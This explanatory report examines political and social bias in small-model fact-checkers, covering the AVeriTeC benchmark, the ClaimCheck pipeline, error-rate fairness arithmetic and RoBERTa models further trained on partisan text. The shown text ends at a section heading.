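# Social and political bias in small language models that select evidence and judge claims

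## How small models check facts, and what counts as bias

An automated fact-checker takes a factual claim, looks for evidence and returns a verdict with reasons. Language models now do much of this work. They write the search queries, summarize the results and decide whether the evidence supports the claim. They learned from text that people wrote, mostly on the web, and can carry that text's social and political slants into any of these steps.

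In *Fathom*, Rashid and Hakak (2025) follow one claim through a fact checker built from two small models. The claim is that Sean Connery refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. The first model, Qwen2.5-7B, receives the claim and writes questions about it, together with guessed answers. Here it guessed, confidently but wrongly, that Connery had accepted an invitation from Jobs in 1998 and had filmed a commercial for the iMac G3. The program uses these guesses as search text, not as evidence, because a page on the subject is likely to resemble a plausible answer.

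A retriever, the program that ranks documents by their fit to a query, then works in two steps. A sparse method compares words and keeps 250 passages for each question. A dense method then converts queries and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the ten closest passages. The second model, Phi-4, reads the claim, the questions and up to eight passages for each question. One passage described the letter as a hoax that many people had believed, and the model returned the verdict Refuted. Its explanation still presented as fact that Jobs had asked Connery to appear. The printed reasoning does not show whether that detail came from a retrieved page or the model's memory.

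That memory comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large, mostly web-based collection. What the model can then state without looking anything up is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Retrieval is meant to correct and update this knowledge, but retrieved text can contradict it, and models do not reliably choose the correct one.

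Builders steer a model with a prompt, a set of written instructions whose wording can strongly affect the model's output. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) used BLOOM, a seven-billion-parameter model, to generate search questions. Their prompt began "Outrageously, SPEAKER claimed that CLAIM" and went on to announce criticism. They found this hostile tone crucial for finding useful pages that a search on the claim alone had missed. It also meant that their checker searched for reasons to disbelieve every claim, whoever had made it.

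Fact-checking systems differ a good deal in how finely they divide the work. In *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, Ullrich and Drchal (2025) search with the claim itself, then give ten long excerpts, up to about 33 pages of text, to one model that writes the questions, answers and verdict in a single output. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system of the same name that gives each step its own prompt and records the output.

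### Why builders choose small models

"Small" has no fixed meaning. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for lightweight models such as BERT, and counts even a three-billion-parameter Llama as large. This report uses "small language model" more broadly, for any pretrained model that can run on one consumer or workstation graphics card, up to about 14 billion parameters.

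The case for small models is mostly practical. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, note that journalistic fact-checkers have tight budgets and that these fact-checkers name cost as a major factor in what they adopt. Online commercial models also add delay and raise privacy concerns, and their providers can change them at any time, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce. Akhtar and colleagues therefore ran a competition that required each system to run on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, make no outside calls, and average no more than a minute per claim, and seven teams met these requirements.

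Ullrich and Drchal won with Qwen3-14B. Their system scored 33.2% on a strict measure that credits a correct verdict only when the evidence behind it is adequate. When the organisers put OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o into the same pipeline, without tuning it for that model, the score fell to 26.9%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result doesn't show how Qwen3-14B compares with the best models of late 2026. Putta and colleagues ran a four-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card, at 79 seconds per claim. They put the cost on rented hardware at about $1 per hundred claims, compared with $3 for GPT-4o with web search.

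### AVeriTeC and its four verdicts

Most of these figures come from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of 4,568 real English-language claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Paid annotators extracted each claim from the published fact-check, rewrote it if it made no sense out of context, broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions with answers from the web, and gave a verdict. A different annotator, who saw only the claim and those questions and answers, gave a second verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the process, and if they still differed, the claim was dropped.

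Systems are usually compared on the development set of 500 claims, which divides as follows.

| Verdict | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence backs the claim | 122 | 24.4% |
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim | 305 | 61.0% |
| Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking | Sources disagree, or the claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context | 38 | 7.6% |
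| Not Enough Evidence | The evidence leaves some part of the claim neither supported nor refuted | 35 | 7.0% |

The labels are unbalanced because fact-checkers tend to pick claims they suspect are false. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to offset this by including every claim from their period that a fact-checker had rated true, plus a random selection of the rest, but Refuted was still much more common than the other labels.

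This makes accuracy hard to interpret. A program that reads nothing and always answers "Refuted" scores 61.0%. Putta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, working from parametric knowledge alone, scored 52.0% and GPT-4o 53.2%. They take this as a sign that models store a fair amount of knowledge relevant to truth. That may be right, but both scores are lower than the program's. Fathom reached 72% accuracy on the same 500 claims without correctly identifying a single Conflicting one. In the newer test set for the 2025 competition, the Refuted share was even higher, at 71.9%, and Akhtar and colleagues note that systems that lean towards Refuted gain an advantage. This lean harms people who made true claims, because their claims are more likely to be judged false.

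### Three ways to measure bias

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, use "bias" for any consistent, predictable pattern in a model's output that comes from the model itself. Their example is the caution of Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half the claims when asked for verdicts without any retrieved evidence. That is a defect in a fact-checker, but a model that is equally cautious about everyone is not socially or politically biased, because such bias requires a difference between groups or sides. Researchers can look for that difference in the verdicts, the errors or the evidence.

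The most direct test uses matched pairs of inputs that have the same factual content but differ in one feature. One version of a claim might say "estate tax" and the other "death tax", or the prompt might describe the person asking as a conservative in one version and a progressive in the other. Apart from random variation, any change in the verdict comes from that feature, so the tester doesn't need to know which verdict was right. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same input can produce different verdicts on two runs. The tester therefore has to know how often verdicts change when the input stays the same, and in which direction. Ten changed verdicts in a hundred pairs may be random variation if five move in each direction, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten moving against the same side.

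A gap in error rates between groups is a different kind of evidence, and measuring it requires knowing the right answers. The two relevant rates are the share of a group's true claims that the checker wrongly refutes and the share of its false claims that the checker lets through. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, explain that too much scrutiny burdens people who spoke truthfully, while too little leaves a group's audience more exposed to falsehoods. *Yesterday's News* (2024) reports on misinformation detectors that wrongly flagged reliable publishers outside the political left and centre at a substantially higher rate than reliable publishers within them, in some cases nearly double.

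Evidence can also be biased before any verdict is reached, when the search results come overwhelmingly from one side's sources or arguments. Neumann and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. For example, a list of trusted sources may omit outlets that serve a minority, and a commercial search engine may rank pages by expected clicks. Equal representation is hard to define, because a fair search on a plainly false claim should return mostly pages that refute it, and an even split would be a distortion. It is more useful to compare the results with what was available to find, or with the results of a matched query. A skewed set of documents may not change the verdict, which is a reason to measure bias in the evidence and in the verdict separately.

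### Why equal totals are the wrong test

Counting how often a checker rules against each side doesn't show whether it is biased, because one side may make more false claims. Suppose party A makes 100 claims, of which 60 are false, and party B makes 100, of which 40 are false. A checker that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly refutes 10% of true ones, whichever party made them, would refute 58 of A's claims and 42 of B's. A's supporters would probably call the checker biased, but it is not biased by error rates, which are the same for both parties.

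Now let the checker get worse for B alone, so that it wrongly refutes 20% of B's true claims.

| | Party A | Party B, same error rates | Party B, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims refuted | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| True claims wrongly refuted | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Total refuted | 58 | 42 | 48 |
| Share of refutations that are right | 93% | 86% | 75% |

The totals are now 58 and 48, closer than before, but the checker has become biased. To make both totals 58, it would have to refute 22 of B's 60 true claims.

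Something similar happened in the argument over social media suspensions. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, reports that conservative users in the United States were suspended more often than liberal ones, but also shared more misinformation. The difference in suspensions was therefore not evidence of biased policies. (Nor does it prove the policies fair. For that one would need the error rates.)

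The bottom row of the table holds a less comfortable result. Even when the error rates are identical, a refutation of party B is less trustworthy than a refutation of party A: 36 of 42 are right, against 54 of 58. The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a party's claims that are false, *c* the share of false claims the checker catches, and *f* the share of true claims it wrongly refutes. Then the share of its refutations that are right is

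*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *c* and *f* fixed, this falls as *p* falls, because a more truthful party makes more true claims that the checker can wrongly refute and fewer false ones that it can correctly refute. To make refutations of B as reliable as refutations of A while still catching 90% of false claims, the checker would have to wrongly refute only about 4.4% of B's true claims, compared with 10% of A's. That gap in error rates would disadvantage A.

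Even a better checker would face this trade-off unless it made no mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Chouldechova with showing, in 2017, that these quantities are linked for any classifier. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that output probabilities. A score can mean the same thing in both groups, and also treat both groups' true cases alike and both groups' false cases alike, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate. The choice of measure is therefore partly a moral one, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. For fact-checking, the case for comparing error rates seems reasonably strong, since a speaker who told the truth has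 a fair complaint if party membership makes the claim more likely to be judged false. The bottom row shows how far a reader can trust a "Refuted" label, which is a separate question.

### Who says which claims are true

Error rates are only as reliable as the reference labels, the verdicts that people have marked as correct. When a second set of annotators re-annotated 100 AVeriTeC claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to the same verdict on roughly seven claims in ten. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this agreement substantial, and it is for this task, but they also warn that the labels are "subject to the biases of annotators and journalists". Dropping the claims on which annotators could not agree makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it probably also removes some of the politically contested claims.

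Putta and colleagues give an example of two claims from the 2020 US election, dated four days apart. AVeriTeC labels the claim that Joe Biden wants to ban fracking as Refuted, because Biden never explicitly said he intended to. It labels the claim that Biden *said* he wants to ban fracking as Conflicting, because a 2019 remark pointed towards ending fossil fuels but later statements ruled out a ban. A checker that gave both claims the same verdict would be marked wrong on at least one, but that mistake doesn't seem to show political bias.

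Slanted labels can hide bias, which is worse than adding noise. In the example of party B, with 60 true claims and 40 false ones, imagine that the fact-checkers wrongly labelled 10 of the true claims false. A checker that shares their slant refutes all 10, along with 5 of the other 50 true claims and 36 of the 40 false ones. It has wrongly refuted 15 of 60 true claims, or 25%. Scored against the reference labels, however, it has caught 46 of 50 "false" claims (92%) and wrongly refuted 5 of 50 "true" ones (10%). Those rates are almost the same as its rates on party A, so they don't reveal the bias. Matched pairs do not depend on the labels, so they are worth using alongside error rates.

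The choice of claims is also open to dispute. PolitiFact, which supplied about 15% of AVeriTeC's claims, looks for statements that are verifiable and that might mislead, influence public debate or make a typical reader doubt them, as Sahitaj and colleagues describe. Editors have to use judgement in applying these criteria, and they could apply them differently to the two parties without mislabelling any claims. The 60 and 40 false claims in the example would then reflect what editors picked more than how often each party misleads. Error rates are less sensitive to this than totals are, because they are calculated separately for true and false claims. But selection can still affect them. If editors chose B's true claims from among the ones that sound least likely, even an impartial checker might refute more of them.

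## ClaimCheck: a fact-checker built on a four-billion-parameter model

ClaimCheck checks claims against the live web using a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Putta and colleagues built it to show that a small model can do this well if each task is simple enough. The model, Qwen3-4B, does every step except the web search, with a separate prompt for each. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and ClaimCheck keeps this feature on throughout.

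Most of the wording of ClaimCheck's prompts comes from *DEFAME* (2024), a paper on an earlier fact-checker for text and images. Putta and colleagues shortened the prompts because a small model more easily exceeds its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

### The five modules

The planning prompt tells the model that the available knowledge is insufficient to assess the claim and instructs it to propose web searches, as few as possible but as many as needed, with no repeats. Two lines about comparing images with captions remain from DEFAME, although ClaimCheck handles only text. Qwen3-4B chooses how many searches to run and how to word them, and the prompt doesn't require evidence on both sides. A model inclined to judge the claim false can therefore search mainly for rebuttals, and it can copy loaded words from the claim into its queries. SkillCheck, a later system described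 in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026), gives DEFAME a set of written procedures distilled from the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency AFP, one of which makes a search for counter-evidence mandatory.

The search module sends the queries to Google. In the public demo, it keeps only the top three results, for speed. In the experiments, it dropped pages published after the claim. Qwen3-4B has no influence on this step, so any slant comes from what the web contains and how Google ranks it. With three results, one change in the ranking can replace a third of the evidence.

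Next, the model summarises each page in at most five sentences, keeping only what bears on the claim. If nothing does, it prints "NONE" and ClaimCheck discards the page. The model therefore decides which facts are relevant and which pages to keep. The prompt includes the page's address and asks for the publisher's name, so the model can also treat outlets differently. In the earlier version of ClaimCheck, which Putta and colleagues published in May 2025, a similar relevance check removed all the evidence for 28.4% of claims. They give no such figure for the new version.

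In the synthesis step, the model writes one to three paragraphs of analysis. The prompt restricts it to the recorded evidence but also allows "commonsense knowledge", so it can draw on whatever it absorbed in pretraining. Putta and colleagues say this step also weighs the reliability of sources, but the printed prompt doesn't include that instruction. The model can request another search if it finds one "extremely necessary". If it quickly accepts evidence that fits its bias and keeps searching when evidence contradicts it, the record will become one-sided.

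It is also unclear whether the extra searching improves accuracy much. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared a single search with several methods of repeated searching, using a nine-billion-parameter model on 293 claims. Repeated searching took two to nine times as many model calls when the evidence was easy to find, and brought no consistent gain. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the evidence was hard to find, and repeated searching did not recover the loss.

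The evaluation prompt contains instructions to summarize the key findings, then write a paragraph on which verdict fits best, under rules discussed below.

Each module adds its output to a shared report, which later modules read. Users can download the report and see which pages the verdict is based on, which is an advantage over a bare label. But a slanted summary also becomes input for every later step, and the report doesn't show pages that the model never searched for.

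### Illustration: "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking"

This is the fracking claim that AVeriTeC labels Refuted. The searches and pages below are invented to show where choices are made, and are not ClaimCheck's output.

In the planning step, Qwen3-4B might search for "Biden ban fracking" or "Biden energy policy fracking". The first query repeats the accusation and will tend to find pages that repeat or rebut it, while the second is more likely to find descriptions of the policy. Suppose the search returns three pages: a report of Biden's 2019 remark about moving away from fossil fuels, a later campaign statement ruling out a ban, and a long article covering both.

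The summary of the long article has to fit into five sentences. It can accurately lead with the 2019 remark and mention the denial briefly, or do the reverse. In the synthesis, the model might treat the later statement as Biden's current position or as an election-year retreat from what he really wants. The second reading requires an assumption about his motives, which a model could easily and wrongly treat as common sense.

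The verdict is nearly settled by the evaluation step. If the record mostly covers the denials, the verdict will be Refuted. If it mostly covers the remark, the model can call the claim Supported, because the rules base the verdict on the overall weight of evidence. The model is unlikely to choose Conflicting Evidence, because ClaimCheck reserves that verdict for reputable sources that irreconcilably contradict each other, and these sources agree about what Biden said and when.

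That rule does no harm here, but AVeriTeC also uses the label for cherry-picking, which ClaimCheck's rules leave out of the definition. People often select facts misleadingly in political argument, and the prompt has no proper verdict for this.

### How accurate it is

| System | Model | Claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Qwen3-4B | 500 | 52.0% |
| Earlier ClaimCheck | Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 62.6% |
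| ClaimCheck | Qwen3-4B | 500 | 76.4% |
| ClaimCheck | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 75.0% |
| ClaimCheck | Qwen3-32B | 100 | 76.0% |
| ClaimCheck | o4-mini | 100 | 67.0% |

The 24-point gain over the same model without evidence suggests that searching matters a great deal. (Putta and colleagues cite their earlier paper for the 52.0%, but its table lists Qwen2.5-7B at 26.0% and has no entry for Qwen3-4B.) The 14-point gain over the earlier ClaimCheck can't be attributed to any one change, because the developers changed the model, the prompts, the search procedure and the verdict rules. The earlier version also had separate steps, and they had even trained its verdict model on AVeriTeC.

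Putta and colleagues call ClaimCheck's score of 76.4% the state of the art. The best previous system, HerO, scored 75.2%, or six fewer correct verdicts out of 500. The standard error on 500 claims is about 1.9 points, so the two systems are practically level, but HerO used a 70-billion-parameter model and ClaimCheck uses one with four billion.

The smaller experiments need more caution. For 100 claims at 75% accuracy, the standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 100, or about 4.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 84%. The 32-billion-parameter model got one more claim right than the four-billion-parameter model, and Putta and colleagues conclude that scale isn't the main driver of performance. They may be right, but a test this size could easily miss a five-point advantage for the larger model.

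They used the same 100 claims to find out where written-out reasoning helps.

| Reasoning | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| On in every module | 75 |
| Off in planning only | 71 |
| Off in summarisation only | 66 |
| Off in synthesis only | 72 |
| Off in evaluation only | 65 |
| Off in every module | 54 |

The overall drop of 21 points is too large to be chance, but the drops of four points for planning and three for synthesis could be. Since every run used the same claims, the significance of a drop depends on how many claims changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. For planning, the strongest evidence for a real drop would be that four claims got worse and none got better. Even if changes were random, all four would go the same way one time in eight. For synthesis, with three claims, it would be one time in four.

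The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger for summarisation and evaluation, where turning it off lowered the score by nine and ten. But a drop of nine is statistically significant at the usual one-in-twenty threshold only if no more than four claims changed from wrong to right, and the paper doesn't report that number. Turning reasoning on in only one module gave scores between 59 and 61, which are too close together to rank the modules. The paper concludes that reasoning matters most in synthesis and evaluation, but its table shows the largest drops for summarisation and evaluation.

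Summarisation also produced the main fault found in the error analysis. Despite the five-sentence limit, Qwen3-4B often wrote very long summaries that repeated much of the page. When the prompt grew long, the model tended to summarise all of it, not just the page. This added noise to later steps and sometimes overflowed the context window, especially after a renewed search. It could also distort the balance of evidence, although Putta and colleagues don't discuss this. Because the prompt contains the report so far, a summary of the third page may repeat content from the first page, which can make one source look like two.

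Putta and colleagues think the drop to 67.0% with OpenAI's o4-mini happened because they had optimised the prompts for Qwen3. If so, the 76.4% result depends on using those prompts with Qwen3, and another small model might do considerably worse in the same modules.

### Where scores stand in 2026

ClaimCheck's figure still compares well with the results that Chen and colleagues reported in October 2026. The best of those was 76.9%, from SkillCheck running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a 95% interval from 73.1% to 80.5%. DEFAME running on Qwen3.5-35B reached 66.9%. The comparison with ClaimCheck is rough because they searched AVeriTeC's stored documents instead of the live web and removed nine duplicate claims.

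Their best system scored 47.7% on macro-F1, 29 points below its accuracy. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict and gives all four verdicts equal weight. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that unbalanced labels can cause a gap of up to 20 points between the two measures. Putta and colleagues report only accuracy, so ClaimCheck's performance on the rarer verdicts is unknown.

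Competition scores look lower because they use the stricter measure that also tests the evidence. The system that won the first AVeriTeC competition scored 63% on that measure, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), but Putta and colleagues list it at 72.4% on plain accuracy. The organisers changed the evidence test for 2025, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains, so scores from the two years aren't comparable either.

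Another weakness of all the AVeriTeC scores is that the claims are old. The 500 development claims date from 2020 or earlier, and *DEFAME* warns that GPT-4o has very likely seen many AVeriTeC claims and their verdicts in pretraining. The same is probably true of Qwen3, and ClaimCheck's date limit on searches can't remove what the model learned in pretraining. SkillCheck with GPT-4o scored 74.8% on AVeriTeC but 60.1% on claims that fact-checkers first covered after GPT-4o's training data ended. The newer claims use somewhat different labels and some come with images, so memorization may explain only part of the difference.

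### When missing evidence counts as refutation

ClaimCheck's verdict rules push the model hard towards Supported or Refuted. A claim is Supported if strong evidence backs its main point, even when some details are unconfirmed. It is Refuted if strong evidence contradicts its main point or if no credible source supports it. Not Enough Evidence is "a last-resort option only", for claims too vague to evaluate or cases with "genuinely no relevant evidence available after a thorough search", and even weak evidence rules it out.

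Two of these rules conflict when a search finds nothing. The claim should be marked Refuted because no credible source supports it, but it can also be marked Not Enough Evidence because there is no relevant evidence. The prompt has no rule for choosing between them, so the choice is left to Qwen3-4B.

DEFAME's instructions for AVeriTeC follow the benchmark's definition of Refuted, which requires contradicting evidence. They tell the model to avoid the "argument from ignorance", the fallacy of treating a claim as false because nobody has shown it to be true. DEFAME labels unsupported claims Not Enough Information. Putta and colleagues reused its prompts but reversed this rule. In May 2025 they had counted such reasoning as a mistake, when their earlier system refuted a claim about a scam involving fake Santander bank cards because it had found no supporting evidence.

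They don't explain the change, but there are plausible reasons for it. Small models tend to answer Not Enough Evidence even when they have the evidence they need. This was the main fault of the models without extra training in the earlier ClaimCheck, where Qwen2.5-7B without that training got only 28.0% of verdicts right. On the development set, refuted claims outnumber Not Enough Evidence claims by almost nine to one, so Refuted is usually the better guess when the system finds no support for a claim. A system that never gave either of the two rarer verdicts could still reach 85.4% accuracy.

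Pavlíček and colleagues show that the opposite policy can make a checker less accurate. Their program accepted a verdict of Supported or Refuted only if the model had marked at least one passage as clearly pointing that way. This lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC claims by six points, to 65.0%. Across all their claims, 34 that should have received a firm verdict were labelled as lacking evidence, although the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them.

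A lack of support can also be good evidence that a claim is false. One AVeriTeC claim attributes a remark about "stupid questions" to Amy Coney Barrett at a Supreme Court confirmation hearing. SkillCheck found no source for the words and answered Refuted, which matches the label. This reasoning is sound because a real remark at such a hearing would almost certainly appear in a transcript.

The reasoning is much weaker for a village election, a small minority's history or a local health programme, where a true claim may have left nothing that Google can find. Putta and colleagues did not test this, but the effect follows from the rule. Suppose, in an invented example, that the checker judges 100 true and 100 false claims on a well-covered subject, and the same number on a thinly covered one. If the search finds credible support for 95 of the true claims on the first subject and 60 on the second,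 and the checker refutes every claim without support, it wrongly refutes 5 true claims on the first and 40 on the second. If it also refutes 95 of the false claims on each subject, a "Refuted" label is right 95% of the time on the well-covered subject and about 70% of the time on the thinly covered one.

The problem in this example could arise even with an unprejudiced model. If one region or community had fewer pages about it, its members' true statements would be refuted more often. A matched-pair test that changed only a loaded word could miss the problem, because both versions of the claim would lack the same evidence. Comparing error rates between well-covered and thinly covered topics would reveal it.

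The rules don't hurt every true claim on a topic with little coverage. SkillCheck failed on the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas, which AVeriTeC labels Supported. It found a 2022 estimate of 53.52% and a presidential speech giving the 52% figure, but it required statistics for 2020 and answered Not Enough Evidence. ClaimCheck's tolerance for missing details would favour the correct verdict here. True claims are most at risk when their only support comes from a source that the model doesn't judge "credible", a term the prompt leaves undefined. If Qwen3-4B judges a little-known local newspaper not credible, the verdict can go straight from Supported to Refuted, skipping Not Enough Evidence.

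AVeriTeC is poorly suited to detecting this. Its claims come from professional fact-checkers, who had usually found enough evidence to write an article. Only 7.0% of the development claims are labelled Not Enough Evidence, compared with 12.1% of the newer claims added for the 2024 competition. An obscure local claim typed in by a user is even less like the claims on which ClaimCheck scored 76.4%.

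### Does dividing the work reduce bias?

Dixit and Pandey (2026) argue in *R2VC* that a single prompt mixes up retrieval, reasoning and confidence, while separate modules let builders locate a failure and replace one component without retraining the rest. Their modular system raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 74.5% to 84.7% on FEVER, a benchmark of claims derived from Wikipedia. They also gave the model extra training and had it generate 16 candidate answers per claim, so the division into modules wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

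An example from Pavlíček and colleagues shows how a record of each step helps locate an error. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found the right sentence, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a checking rule changed it to "not enough information". Someone who saw only the final answer would have blamed the search.

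It is less certain that dividing the judgement among several roles improves it. In a second experiment, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave a nine-billion-parameter model prepared evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. Judging alone, the model was right on 186. They then tried a procedure in which two roles proposed quotations for and against the claim, another role examined each quotation without knowing which side had proposed it, and a program determined the verdict. Letting this procedure overrule the single judge whenever it reached a decision raised the total to 195. Asking the same judge five times and taking the majority gave 196, with a similar amount of computation. Using a different model family for the examining role did not make the decisions more reliable or more independent of the judge.

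Putta and colleagues don't isolate the effect of modularity in ClaimCheck. They turn reasoning on and off inside the modules, but they never give Qwen3-4B the same evidence and ask it to do everything in one prompt. So even the claim that modules improve accuracy rests on comparisons between systems that differ in many other ways.

ClaimCheck acknowledges that Qwen3-4B may reflect social, political or cultural biases from its web-scale training data, and that these can surface in the planning, in the summaries and "especially in the final evaluation stage". It says that modular decomposition and prompt engineering "partially address" the problem, but that bias in evidence selection and synthesis remains a concern, particularly for politically sensitive or underrepresented topics.

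The paper doesn't test that partial remedy. It reports accuracy without breaking it down by party, region or subject, and it uses no matched pairs. None of the four printed prompts mentions political neutrality or balance between sources. The instruction to rely on recorded evidence may help somewhat by limiting how much the model draws on memory, but it can't correct a one-sided record. Because the same model fills every role, any lean in Qwen 3 could push the search, the summaries and the verdict in the same direction, so splitting the work might let a bias enter at several steps. Later sections discuss Qwen 3's answers to political questionnaires.

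ClaimCheck's design would make this fairly easy to investigate. A tester could enter a matched pair of claims and compare the reports to see where they first diverge. Giving the evaluation module identical evidence for both versions would separate bias in the verdict from bias in the search. For topics with little evidence, the tester could remove the useful evidence and count how often the system still reaches a firm verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues did this with models that were free to abstain, the models still decided 7% to 14% of claims. That share would probably be much higher under ClaimCheck's rules, and most of the additional verdicts would probably be Refuted.

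## RoBERTa trained further on partisan text, then set to detect misinformation

Putta and colleagues didn't test whether slant in the training text affects ClaimCheck's verdicts. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) had already examined how political slant in training text affects misinformation labels, using much smaller models. Feng, Park and colleagues further trained copies of RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text, taught each copy to detect hate speech and misinformation, and compared the copies' mistakes.

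The models were RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019. The versions used had roughly 125 million parameters each. RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation, but after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) it can sort texts into categories.

Feng and colleagues assembled six collections of text, with one each for left, centre and right from both news and Reddit. They sorted the news using ratings from AllSides, which classifies outlets by political lean. For Reddit, they used lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums and treated non-political forums as the centre. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, to test whether text without them could also cause unfairness.

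The extra training worked like pretraining, so nobody told the models which statements were true or which party was right. Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and its four left and right versions on the same labelled examples with the same settings. Since only the partisan text differed, any difference in the models' mistakes beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from that text. The opinions in the text may not be the cause, though, because left-leaning and right-leaning forums also differ in their subjects and vocabulary, and the experiment can't separate those differences from political ones.

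### How far the models moved

Feng and colleagues measured political lean with the political compass test, a much-criticised questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. They had RoBERTa fill the gap in "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from the conservative side (2.97) to the liberal side (−3.03). Most other shifts were small. Feng and colleagues report that RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 with Reddit text and 0.64 with news, and its economic score by 0.90 and 0.61. The 1.60 can't be the average size of the three Reddit shifts, because one shift of 6.00 would bring that average to at least 2.00. Shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out, in which case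 the averages understate how far individual versions moved.

Training on more partisan text, or for longer, didn't push RoBERTa to the ends of the political scale. The date of the text mattered somewhat. Most versions trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 scored further from the centre than those trained on earlier text.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

The hate-speech data had about 160,000 examples, sorted by target group. The misinformation data had 29,556 items from a PolitiFact dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on the two classes (hateful or not, misinformation or not).

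| Extra training text | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74% | 88.80% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75% | 88.61% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78% | 87.84% |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45% | 86.51% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34% | 86.01% |

Feng and colleagues describe overall performance as consistent across the versions. That is fair for hate speech, where the best and worst versions differ by less than half a point, but they differ by 2.8 points on misinformation, where the two right-trained versions did worst.

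Larger differences appear when the hate-speech results are divided by target group.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93% | 89.84% | 88.81% | 88.03% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19% | 89.96% | 88.91% | 88.43% |
| Men | 85.63% | 86.20% | 86.93% | 83.69% |
| White people | 86.22% | 85.13% | 86.35% | 86.86% |

The left-trained versions were more accurate at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. The right-trained versions were slightly more accurate when the target was white people, but when the target was men, one right-trained version was the most accurate of all the versions and the other was the least accurate.

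The results in Feng and colleagues' appendix don't suggest that the right-trained versions generally overlooked racism, though the paper does include an example of this. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit caught 87.4% of the hate speech against Black people, while the version trained on left-leaning news caught 84.7%. The Reddit version was less accurate because it raised more false alarms, with 76.4% of its flags correct compared with 82.4% for the news version. The results for Muslims show the same pattern.

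Feng and colleagues report that left-trained versions were stricter on misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more of it from left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while right-trained versions did the opposite. For example, both left-trained versions caught a false item in which Trump spoke of record crime, and both right-trained versions accepted it. The results were reversed for a false item quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint. The original RoBERTa classified both items correctly.

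Two checkers can have the same average detection rate even if one misses more false stories from the left and the other misses more from the right. Suppose there are 100 false stories from each side. One checker catches 90 from the right and 80 from the left, and the other catches 80 from the right and 90 from the left. Both catch 170 of 200, so a builder who compared only the totals would think them interchangeable.

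The outlet results need more caution than the hate-speech results because they seem to rest on very few items. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 96.30% on *National Review*, which matches 26 correct answers out of 27. With that few items, one more mistake would have lowered the score by nearly four points. The pattern is also less consistent than the summary suggests. The positive labels from the version trained on right-leaning Reddit were correct more often than those from its left-leaning counterpart on *New York Times* items (91.8% against 82.1%), but also on Fox items (97.4% against 92.7%).

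The differences between outlets may come from their style as well as their politics. *Yesterday's News* cites earlier research in which misinformation detectors learned publishers' quirks more than the content of the articles. The partisan news collections used for the extra training may well have included some of the outlets in the test, so a version of the model could have learned an outlet's style along with its politics.

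### Combining models with different leans

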